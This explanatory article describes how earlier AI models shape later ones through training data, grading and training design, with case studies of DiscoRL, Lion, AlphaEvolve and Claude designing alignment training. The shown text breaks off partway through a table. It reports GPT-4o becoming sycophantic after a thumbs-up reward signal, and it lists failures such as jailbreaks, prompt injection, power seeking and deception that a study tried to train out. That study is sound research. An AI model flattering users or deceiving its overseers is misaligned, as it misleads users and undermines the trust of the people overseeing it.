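# AI-designed training procedures and explanations that reach back through earlier models

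## Two ways to explain a trained model, and what earlier models contribute

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use existing models to help make new ones. An existing model may write some of a new model's training text, grade the new model's answers during training, or propose the training procedure itself. If the new model behaves unexpectedly, part of the reason may lie in the older model, or in whatever helped to make the older model. An explanation can therefore reach back through several earlier models. Whether it needs to depends first on which of two kinds of explanation someone wants, and people often confuse the two.

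A *successor* is a model built using the outputs, judgements, code or designs of an earlier model. Successors and the earlier models behind them form a *lineage*, which can be a single chain or a network. Any earlier model in the lineage is an *ancestor*. A *trait* is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, good, bad or neutral, such as the habit of using goblin metaphors that spread through OpenAI's models.

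### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple units ("neurons"). The weights start out random. During the first stage, pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in sentences from a vast collection of text, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent keeps adjusting the weights slightly to make the correct words more probable. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* puts the number of adjustments in the trillions. No engineer writes the rules the network ends up following. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

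An earlier model can already contribute at this stage by writing documents for the collection, choosing which other documents to keep, or writing the training code.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later training stages for the models in ChatGPT. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the base model trains on a broad set of ideal responses, which OpenAI says come from "humans or existing models". Using earlier models at this stage is therefore ordinary practice.

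The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The relative weight of these signals affects the resulting model. An earlier model can supply the ratings. Developers often train a separate network to imitate human ratings, or have a language model grade answers against written criteria.

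In the last stage, selection, developers test several candidates and decide which to release, without changing any weights. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately, combines them into one updated model, and puts that candidate through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. If an earlier model grades the evaluations, it affects which candidate developers release.

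### Data, judging and design

In the *data route*, an ancestor influences a successor that trains on the text or other outputs the ancestor produced. Suppose an older model ends most of its answers with a question to the user, and its developer puts ten thousand of those answers into the fine-tuning set for a new model. The new model will probably end its answers with questions too. When the purpose of the training is for a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, researchers call it *distillation*.

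In the *judging route*, an ancestor influences a new model through its scores, rewards, labels or filters. Suppose people write every fine-tuning example, but the older model scores the new model's answers during reinforcement learning and tends to score long answers higher. The new model becomes long-winded without training on any text the older model wrote.

In the *design route*, an ancestor influences a later model by choosing its learning rule, training method, code or experiment. Suppose an older model plans the order of the training data and puts tidy newspaper prose before social-media chatter. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, encountered this choice as an undergraduate. She told Quanta that a simple task early in training is "poison" when one tries to scale up, because the network gets locked into easy solutions. The older model would therefore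 have a lasting effect on its successor without having written or judged any of its text.

These routes are easy to distinguish in theory but can be hard to separate in a real training run. A single earlier model might write the examples, grade the answers and debug the code, and it could pass on the same trait in all three ways.

### Mechanism explanations and origin explanations

A model's ability to write French can be explained in two ways. A *mechanism explanation* (philosophers call it constitutive) describes how a model's present parts produce a behaviour. In Saphra's illustration, one neuron among millions becomes active just before the model outputs French, and a researcher who increases that activity gets more French. An *origin explanation* (philosophers call it etiological) describes how the model came to have those parts. For this model, the explanation would be that the pretraining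 text contained a good deal of French, and that the adjustments which improved the network's guesses about French sentences also built up that neuron. If an earlier model had translated some of that text from English, the origin explanation would also include the earlier model, but the mechanism explanation would stay the same.

Both explanations are causal, but they are useful for different repairs. Someone who knows about the neuron can reduce the French in the existing model, while someone who knows about the data can build the next model without French but might not know what to change in this one.

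In philosophy of science, a mechanism explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024). The test for causation is intervention: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible change to X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with all other variables held fixed. One can open a mechanical clock and look at its parts. But even a complete mathematical description of every step in a language model would not explain why it behaves as it does in a particular context, because the description would only restate what the model does.

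The best-known worked example explains how a language model can predict B after the sequence ABABA. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) summarises the explanation. Certain attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, search for an earlier A, in combination with other heads that attend to whatever came after it. Researchers call these induction heads. The strictest definition in the field requires a complete causal path from input to output, and this explanation covers only part of that path. It leaves out how the model identifies ABABA as a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting one.

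The original work on induction heads does not address why these heads accumulate during training, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in a paper comparing neuroscience with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks). The cause could be the architecture or the training settings. They think that without knowing the cause, it would be difficult to edit such systems effectively or to build others that use similar algorithms.

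By contrast, OpenAI's explanation of sycophancy in GPT-4o covers how training may have produced the behaviour, but not the mechanism inside the model. An update in April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI tentatively traced this to training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone seem to have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. OpenAI could undo the damage without an explanation by going back to an older version, but it is harder to avoid a repeat without one.

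### Mayr, Tinbergen and the likeness to animals

Biologists make a similar division. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, in "Cause and Effect in Biology", separated proximate causes from ultimate ones. A proximate cause acts on the organism directly, as when day length alters the concentration of a hormone in a bird's brain. An ultimate cause is the historical reason an organism has one trait and not another, often natural selection. In Mayr's example of migration, the proximate question is how a bird times its departure and finds its way, and the ultimate question is what advantage led its ancestors to become migratory. Mayr thought that many heated arguments about "the cause" of something arose because one side was talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) criticises Mayr's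 distinction at length but still calls that observation undoubtedly correct.

Two years after Mayr, Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), divided the subject into four questions. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applied them to machines. With slight changes, they apply to a trained network as follows.

| Tinbergen's question | For a bird's song | For a trait of a trained network |
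|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which nerves and muscles produce the song? | Which weights and activations produce the behaviour? |
| Development | How did this bird learn to sing? | How did the training run form those weights? |
| Evolution | How did the song arise among the bird's ancestors? | Which earlier models supplied data, judgements or designs? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird to survive and breed? | What makes users and developers keep the behaviour? |

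Mayr's distinction differs slightly from the one between mechanism and origin. Mayr classed an individual's development as proximate, and Rahwan and colleagues do the same for machines, which groups a training run with the weights it produced. An origin explanation covers both development and evolution. Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen* describes a 2021 proposal by Bergman and Beehner that suits models better. It orders the questions by time scale, from the instant through the lifetime to evolutionary time, and treats function as a consequence. For a language model, the time scales would be the moment of answering, the training run and the lineage.

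Rahwan and colleagues themselves qualify the analogy with biological evolution. They note that most animals have two parents and one moment of transmission, while algorithms inherit much more flexibly and have a designer with an objective in the background. Variation in AI also need not be blind, as biological mutation is. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare top-down direction of AI's evolution to deliberate breeding. Andrew Berry, who teaches evolutionary biology at Harvard, went further and told Gizmodo Australia that the parallel is "bereft of meaning" because technology passes horizontally and not from parent to offspring. When YouTube changes its recommendation algorithm, for example, every copy of the app reflects the change at once, whatever its own history.

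Berry's objection does real damage to the picture of a family tree. It does less to the four questions, which make sense for anything with a history, and nothing stops a lineage from being a network in which one model has dozens of sources. (Berry would rather study machines through the history of technology, which also asks where things came from.)

A less obvious but probably more important difference is that an ancestor model can take part throughout its successor's training, scoring answers or setting the learning rate, whereas a migrating bird's remote ancestors take no part in its upbringing. Development and ancestry then overlap. Laland and colleagues use similarly awkward cases from biology to argue against Mayr. The peacock's tail evolved under the mating preferences of peahens, and those preferences evolved along with the tail, so the source of selection was itself changing. Earthworms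 alter the soil they live in, and the altered soil affects which later earthworms survive and reproduce. A judge model whose successor becomes the next judge is more like the peahen than like the seasons that prompt a bird to migrate.

### The case for history and the case for the finished model

Saphra's argument for studying origins also borrows from biology. Its motto adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's claim that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, replacing biology with AI and evolution with stochastic gradient descent. Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023, gives that name to methods that look only at the final state of a model. A researcher using these methods can find a tidy structure and invent a just-so story about its purpose, without ever learning whether the model uses it. Some structures may be vestigial,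 like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training. In image classifiers, for example, some neurons respond very strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, and so look essential, but preventing such neurons from developing during training improves performance.

One reply is that mechanism researchers also run experiments, in which they switch a neuron off and see what breaks. Saphra answers, in the interview with Quanta Magazine, that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so silencing it may ruin the model's French for reasons other than the one the researcher has in mind. The timing of changes during training gives further evidence. In masked language models, which fill in missing words, one type of internal structure developed first, and immediately afterwards the models improved quickly at certain difficult points of grammar. That is roughly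 what one would expect if the structure caused the improvement.

Saphra ran into the same problem. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) and found that the models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently to new inputs. Nobody could tell from the finished models alone whether one cluster was just an earlier stage of the other, which would have meant only that some runs were slower. Checkpoints, saved copies of a model from partway through training, showed that models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, though some others moved to the better cluster.

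Saphra concedes that causal claims require interventions, and that watching a training run is not an intervention. Saphra also concedes that simple claims about a finished model, such as that a neuron activates when some property is present, can be made without studying the model's training history.

The main argument for studying a model's present mechanisms is that it helps people control the model. Millière and Buckner argue that examining a model's learning objective or architecture will not reveal how it manages hard tasks, whereas knowing the mechanism offers ways to manipulate the behaviour. He et al. hope this knowledge will help predict what networks do across many situations and solve problems like toxic output. They would measure understanding by how much better it makes people at fixing existing systems or training better ones. Mechanism explanations face two problems by that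 measure. Networks sometimes compensate for a component that researchers have tampered with, and different networks can perform the same function by different mechanisms, so a finding about an ancestor's neurons may not hold for its successor even if both show the same trait. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability tools during training to shape what a model learns from each datapoint, which would make knowledge of mechanisms part of the model's origin.

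Saphra's argument concerns the history of one network, from random weights to finished model. To justify also studying the earlier models that wrote its training data, the argument needs a further step, which is to show that the history of that single run leaves something out.

### The training record and screening off

The *training record* of a model is everything that determined its training run: the starting weights, the data and their order, the reward signals, the code, the settings and the random seeds. An ancestor can contribute to the run only through items in this record. Text it generated appears in the data, its scores are among the reward signals, and its designs are part of the code and settings.

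An intermediate cause *screens off* an earlier one when, with the intermediate cause held fixed, the earlier one no longer changes the probability of the effect. Write A for the ancestor's trait, R for the training record and M for the successor's trait. The record screens off the ancestor's trait when

P(M | R, A) = P(M | R)

The left side is the probability that the successor has its trait, given the record and the ancestor's trait, and the right side is the same probability given the record alone. Laland and colleagues describe Mayr's view of evolution in these terms. Given an animal's present genes and environment, its trait is independent of everything earlier, so a proximate explanation can leave out earlier generations, while the ultimate explanation accounts for the genes and the environment.

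Someone who knows only that the older model closed its answers with questions has good reason to expect the new model to do the same, so P(M | A) is higher than P(M). Learning about the habit doesn't improve the prediction for someone who already has the whole record, including the ten thousand answers. If a person had typed exactly the same answers, the same run would have produced the same model. It is therefore debatable whether the older model still belongs in the explanation.

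The equation assumes a complete record. If the log contains only the entry "ten thousand synthetic answers" and the text is gone, the older model's habit is still informative. Outsiders usually lack a complete record. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints from the middle of training, and access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer.

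## Learning rules and training code found by automated search

Every training record includes a learning rule, the procedure that turns a network's experience into changes to its weights. Engineers wrote these rules by hand for decades, but automated searches now produce some of them, along with some of the training code. An earlier program or model can therefore influence a later one by supplying the rule or code used to train it.

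How much the search matters to an explanation depends largely on the form of what the search found. DiscoRL produced a neural network that nobody can read line by line. Lion is a formula a few lines long, and AlphaEvolve found faster ways to do arithmetic that Google was already doing.

### How DiscoRL finds a learning rule

DiscoRL, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, finds learning rules for reinforcement-learning agents, which are networks that act in an environment such as a video game and receive rewards. An agent outputs a policy, which is a probability for each available action. It usually also makes predictions that help it learn, most often an estimate of future reward. Under one standard hand-written rule, the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent moves that estimate towards the reward it just received plus its own estimate for the next state.

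DiscoRL replaces the hand-written learning rule with a second neural network, the meta-network. Finding a learning rule from the experience of learners is called *meta-learning*. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) had already used meta-learning to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions, starting from simple tasks such as grid worlds.

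A published set of reading notes on the *Nature* paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, sets out the update. Besides its policy π, each agent has two outputs, y and z, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. (z also depends on which action the agent is considering.) After the agent has played for a while, the meta-network receives a short stretch of that play, with the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal wherever a game ended. It processes the stretch backwards in time, so later events can affect its outputs for earlier moments. Those outputs are targets: π̂ for the policy, ŷ and ẑ for the predictions. The agent's weights θ then change so as to reduce

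L(θ) = E[ D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux ]

where E is an average over the agent's experience and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. L_aux covers two further predictions whose meaning the designers fixed in advance, one of which is the value of each action.

Suppose an agent moves left or right with probability 0.5 each, and it has just moved right and then received a reward. The meta-network might output a target of 0.7 for right and 0.3 for left. The distance between the target and the agent's current probabilities, using the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. One small update might then raise the probability of moving right to 0.52.

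The meta-network's own weights, η, start out random, so its first targets are useless. Improving them requires two quantities: how a change to the rule would alter the agent, and how that alteration would affect the agent's reward J. The chain rule of calculus combines them into a *meta-gradient*:

∇η J ≈ E[ (∇η θ)(∇θ J) ]

In a toy case, a rule with parameter η changes an agent's only weight from θ to θ + 0.1η. Raising η by one unit raises the new weight by 0.1. If each unit of weight adds 2 points of reward, the meta-gradient is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so η should increase. DiscoRL computes the meta-gradient through a window of successive updates for a large population of agents, each in its own environment, that share one meta-network. After discovery ends, η stays fixed and new agents learn from scratch with the finished rule.

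The rule called Disco57 came from 57 Atari games. Agents that learned with it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, higher than any hand-designed rule published before. (The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores. Atari researchers conventionally scale scores so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1.)

The rule was discovered using the same games, so results on unseen environments are better evidence. Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It also came third on the 2021 NetHack Challenge leaderboard without the hand-built subtasks that experts can add for that game. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a larger set of environments that added ProcGen and the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. It roughly matched Disco57 on Atari and did better on the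 other benchmarks, reaching human level on Crafter.

Oh and colleagues also examined what the outputs without assigned meanings had come to represent. These predictions carried information about large rewards in the near future and about how random the policy would be. They often spiked just before a large reward, and they depended on different parts of the screen than the policy and the value estimate did. Disturbing later predictions strongly changed the current targets, so the rule builds its targets partly from predictions about the future. DQN does this too, but its inventors wrote it in, whereas in DiscoRL it emerged from the search. People still designed DiscoRL's agent architecture, the form of the loss and the procedure for improving the rule.

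### Lion, a rule short enough to read

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for an optimizer, the part of a learning rule that converts gradients into weight changes. For each weight, the gradient gives the direction of change that increases the error and how steeply the error rises. They wrote each candidate as a short program and started from AdamW, the standard hand-written optimizer. The search repeatedly drew two programs from a population of a thousand, copied the better one with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. To score a candidate, they used it to train a small network for up to 20 minutes on one chip. Promising programs then had to beat the baseline on tasks ten and a hundred times larger. When the researchers tried two million random programs, the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

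The winning program contained a good deal of clutter. Chen and colleagues removed an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality, and a hyperbolic cosine whose result the program overwrote before using it. They named what was left Lion, for "EvoLved Sign Momentum". For a weight w with gradient g and momentum m, which is a running average of past gradients, one step is

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

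new w = w − lr × (sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

Here sign(c) is +1 or −1, lr is the learning rate, and λ sets a pull towards zero called weight decay.

For example, suppose a weight of 0.5 has momentum 0.02 and gradient −0.3, with lr = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. Then c = 0.018 − 0.030 = −0.012, so the sign is −1. The bracket is −1 + 0.05 = −0.95, and the weight rises to 0.50095, as it would with a gradient of −3,000. The momentum becomes 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168.

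Lion's sign step moves weights with tiny gradients as far as weights with enormous ones. One unusual batch of data therefore cannot move a weight far in a single step, though it can change the momentum and so affect the direction of later steps. Chen and colleagues infer from the sign step that Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW, and a stronger weight decay to match. They also suspect that the sign step acts as noise, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. An image classifier trained with Lion had a higher error on its training images than one trained with AdamW, but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images (77.4% against 75.5%). This explanation, if it is right, does not depend on Lion having been found by automated search.

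Researchers can also repair an optimizer by starting from its formula. The jump from −1 to +1 in Lion's update rule stops some models from converging properly. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, describes a variant called Refined Lion that uses the smoother arctangent function. Its designers needed the update rule but not the thousands of programs that the search rejected.

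The search history explains some things that the formula leaves open, such as its constants. The program found by the evolutionary search updated its running average in two stages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues rounded these to 0.9 and 1.1, which combine to give 0.99. The unrounded constants give about 0.997, a memory roughly three times as long, so the default of 0.99 comes partly from the search and partly from human rounding.

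*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a separate evolutionary search that produced constants whose origin is easier to explain. Its best optimizer weights recent gradients more heavily than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, does, which may suit the 500-step training runs on which the search tested candidates. This search also arrived at sign-based updates, as Lion's had, which is some evidence that their usefulness does not depend on the accidents of one search.

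Knowing how the search worked is also a reason for caution about using its programs on larger tasks. In about half of 50 search runs, the programs soon began to get worse at larger tasks while still improving at the small ones. Lion passed the selection on larger tasks, but its advantage over AdamW shrinks with small training batches and is not statistically significant on some large language datasets.

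### When the rule is itself a network

Nobody can analyse Disco103 in this way. It contains 754,778 numbers, according to Asystemoffields's *disco-103*, a version of the rule for another software library. One possible remedy is to fit a formula to a network's inputs and outputs, which has worked for some simpler learned rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this with other ways of finding rules, and found that formulas scale poorly to rules that have a memory or take many inputs. Disco103 has a memory and takes hundreds of inputs. They also had a language model propose rules as code, and it found effective ones within tens of attempts as long as it had a good rule to start from. Language models can now propose whole training methods as well.

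Strictly speaking, the finished rule screens off its history, because the agents in the discovery population affected later agents only through η. If one logged every target that the meta-network produced while a particular agent learned, even the rule would be unnecessary to explain that agent. But the log would cover only that run, whereas the rule applies to every run, including those that nobody has tried. Even with the rule's weights, though, nobody can tell what it will do in an untried case without running it.

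We can still learn a good deal by running it, however. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls Disco103 an uninspected black box and investigates it by experiment. The rule has a memory, a list of numbers that persists from one update to the next while an agent learns. Luo left the memory alone in some runs of Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, and reset it to zero after every update in others. With the memory intact, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but with the resets they learned well only at multipliers of 1 and above.

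Luo also gave new agents the memory of an agent that had trained with rewards a million times larger. On a scale where perfect play is 1, the new agents scored 0.53 when the rule could revise this memory and 0.02 when Luo restored it after every update.

This explains the mechanism behind one trait, tolerance for rewards of very different sizes, and Luo needed no facts about the discovery process to find it. It doesn't explain how the memory came to work that way. One guess is that the search favoured rules that could handle such rewards because reward sizes vary widely between Atari games. Testing this would mean repeating the discovery with all rewards rescaled to a common size. That is possible in principle, because Oh and colleagues made the whole process deterministic and released the code, but the original discovery of Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours.

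Luo also reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training. Disco103's agents recovered better than DQN's, but the advantage disappeared once DQN's store of past experience matched theirs in size. The advantage had come from that setting, which is found elsewhere in the training record, rather than from the discovered rule.

Changing a rule's history is the direct test of whether that history matters. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) repeated DiscoRL's procedure on a smaller scale with sixteen artificial games, whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Gaspard then trained new agents on ordinary games using the resulting rule, the same meta-network in its random initial state, and Disco103, with DQN for comparison. The table gives the average score of five agents after 4 million steps, where higher is better.

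| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.72 | −227.08 | −97.19 | −82.49 |
| LunarLander | −184.60 | 47.38 | 93.66 | 188.23 |
| Breakout | 1.42 | 3.48 | 1.55 | 9.18 |
| Space Invaders | 149.96 | 178.08 | 219.77 | 297.13 |
| Qbert | 160.75 | 281.85 | 873.60 | 408.95 |
| Seaquest | 74.88 | 189.48 | 440.52 | 388.52 |

GREMLIN and the untrained rule have the same structure and starting weights, so the difference between them is due to discovery, apart from chance variation among agents, which is large in Space Invaders. The difference between GREMLIN and Disco103 is harder to interpret because more than their games differed. GREMLIN had only 225 million steps of experience, compared with roughly 34 billion for the best version of Disco57, and Gaspard did only one discovery run. DeepMind's comparison of Disco57 with Disco103 has a milder form of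 the same problem, because Disco103 used a larger population of agents as well as a wider range of games.

Still, the history suggests where to look for weaknesses. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the goal. Four of the five agents did eventually learn it, but only after the 500,000-step mark. GREMLIN's sixteen games give feedback at every step and end after 128 steps, and Gaspard thinks they may offer few examples of problems that need planning far ahead. A person would be unlikely to come up with that hypothesis by looking at the rule's weights. An earlier, hand-written algorithm also helped choose the experience that shaped the learned one, because Gaspard kept only games on which a variant of DQN had learned to beat simple strategies.

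A learning rule's history can also be misleading. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103, which comes from single-agent environments where nothing else learns, alongside a learning partner in a simulated flocking task. Disco103's results held steady when the partner learned from the games the two played together, but got much worse when an equally active partner learned from separate games. MAPPO, a hand-written rule, did better in both arrangements and about equally well in each. The partner's learning was not enough by itself to hurt Disco103's results, contrary to what its single-agent origin might suggest, and that origin does not obviously predict which arrangement would.

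In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with MAPPO scored 2.99. Luo and Li credit Disco103 with avoiding rigid habits. But with their own partners, Disco103's agents scored 2.81 and MAPPO's scored 18.49, and both kinds of agent did worse with unfamiliar partners than they had before training. Perhaps Disco103's agents acquired fewer bad habits because they learned less overall.

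Luo and Li also tested whether the rule's single-agent origin mattered by training Disco103 further alongside learning partners. In Overcooked, the altered rules changed agents' average scores with strangers by −0.36 and +0.21, depending on the partners' source of experience, while the original rule changed them by +0.38. The margins of error are wide and overlap. One altered rule did help with partners that followed a competent script, but overall the single-agent origin is still only a suspected explanation.

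### AlphaEvolve and arithmetic that runs faster

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite code. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score any version of it. The system takes earlier versions from a database, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and has Gemini 2.0 Flash or Gemini 2.0 Pro propose changes. It then runs the new version, scores it and adds it to the database.

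One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small and heavily used program that multiplies matrices while Gemini models train. Large multiplications run faster when split into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule of thumb for choosing the tile size, scoring each candidate by its running time on Google's chips. Google collected matrix shapes from real use, then used half to guide the search and half to test the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule of thumb, and Gemini's overall training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

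Gemini 2.0 is therefore an ancestor, by the design route, of any later model that Google trained with this kernel, but that probably doesn't explain any of the later model's traits. Novikov and colleagues point out that the kernel stays correct by construction, because AlphaEvolve changed the tiling but not the mathematical operation. If the new code computes the same function, every weight update is the same and training produces the same model sooner, so someone investigating why that model flatters its users could ignore the kernel.

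Some of AlphaEvolve's edits are less harmless. In another project, it could change almost any part of a training program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. It replaced the optimizer, shrank the starting weights, and added gradient noise and a penalty that pushed the program's solutions towards whole and half numbers. If a solution then contains many halves, the penalty is the obvious explanation.

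Even kernels that compute the same function mathematically can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different tiles can group the same sums differently, which can change the last digits.

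Luo measured such discrepancies between two versions of Disco103 in different software libraries. With identical inputs, their outputs differed by at most 0.0016%, and after an update no weight differed by more than about 0.0003. These small differences can grow. When a game-playing agent has two almost equally good moves, a small difference can change which one it makes, and its experience differs from then on. Lion is especially sensitive to rounding errors. For the weight in the earlier example, a gradient of −0.18 makes c exactly zero, so even the tiniest rounding error determines whether the weight goes up or down.

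A faster kernel can therefore change which particular model comes out of a run, much as a new random seed can. The difference may matter, as it did for the text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters under different seeds. But like a new seed, a new kernel should leave each trait, such as flattery or bluntness, as likely as before, so the model that wrote the kernel wouldn't explain which traits appeared. The exception is a kernel whose rounding errors lean in one direction, as they might if the faster code also kept fewer digits. A developer could check for this by training several small models with each kernel and comparing the range of traits.

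All this assumes that the new code is equivalent to the original, which is harder to establish for some edits than for others. AlphaEvolve also made attention code for a model already in use 32% faster. It did this by editing the compiler's output directly, which could have broken the calculation. The researchers compared every change with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The experts' check matters because random tests can miss rare cases, such as an error that appears only with very long documents. An error like that could give a model a strange trait that did originate in the code.

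The use of the saved computing time is probably a bigger exception than rounding. Google only saves money if it trains the same model on the same data and finishes 1% sooner, but if it uses the time to train on more data, it gets a different model, though the extra 1% is unlikely to make a visible difference. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve also recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centres, which lets more jobs run on the same machines. Some of those jobs could be experiments that would otherwise not have happened.

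GREMLIN is a small example of how cost can affect what gets built. Mainly to stay within budget, Gaspard gave the agents short lists of numbers to learn from instead of images, and lifetimes of 100,000 to 1 million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million in DiscoRL. If those choices weakened the rule, the price of computing belongs in its origin explanation. If a faster kernel lowered that price and allowed longer lifetimes, the training record would still screen off the kernel, because it would already include those lifetimes.

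## Claude designing alignment training for a stronger Claude model

AlphaEvolve gave Google a faster way to do the same arithmetic. Other language models now help determine what a new model learns, and their role is much harder to leave out of an explanation of that model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a coding model that took part in its own development. The team used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Codex also tracked patterns during the training run, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. The early versions count as ancestors of the finished model, even though they share its name. OpenAI does not list the fixes it adopted. A fix that changed how the model talks to users could explain a good deal of its behaviour, while one that stopped a crash would explain about as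 little as a faster kernel does.

### How much of AI development AI now does

*When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, and an Anthropic securities filing put it above 90% for September 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

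Saying that Claude leads research is a stronger claim than saying it writes code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate in September. Anthropic's estimate for February was under 1%. Anthropic based both estimates on ratings by its own models, so Claude models were to some extent rating Claude's work.

People still choose the goals at both companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. More agent activity also doesn't translate directly into faster research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe in August that AI had doubled the pace of its research. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*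 (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

Most of these figures come from companies reporting on themselves, but one part of the work has an outside test. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a small base model, one powerful chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a single benchmark through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Each agent worked on 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without post-training, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%. Agents beat the developers' versions on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one of Google's small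 Gemma models to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Those results were soon outdated. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 post-trained a base model with four billion weights for 104 hours. The resulting model averaged 67.3 on six kinds of task, while the developer's official release averaged 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, it scored 48.2 and the official release scored 47.9. Agents can now do the work that PostTrainBench measures, although these agents had far more computing power than the benchmark allows, up to about 3,300 chip-hours for one model instead of ten.

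### A research loop with no person in it

Post-training also determines much of a model's *alignment*, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether Claude could design alignment training. They worked on ten alignment failures separately, using open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, they withheld one test from the Claude agents.

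| Failure | Behaviour to remove | What was different about the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output | A model using tools as an agent |
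| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert action for needless advantage | Unfamiliar text-adventure games |
| Deception | Stating what the model privately knows to be false | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group affect the text | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
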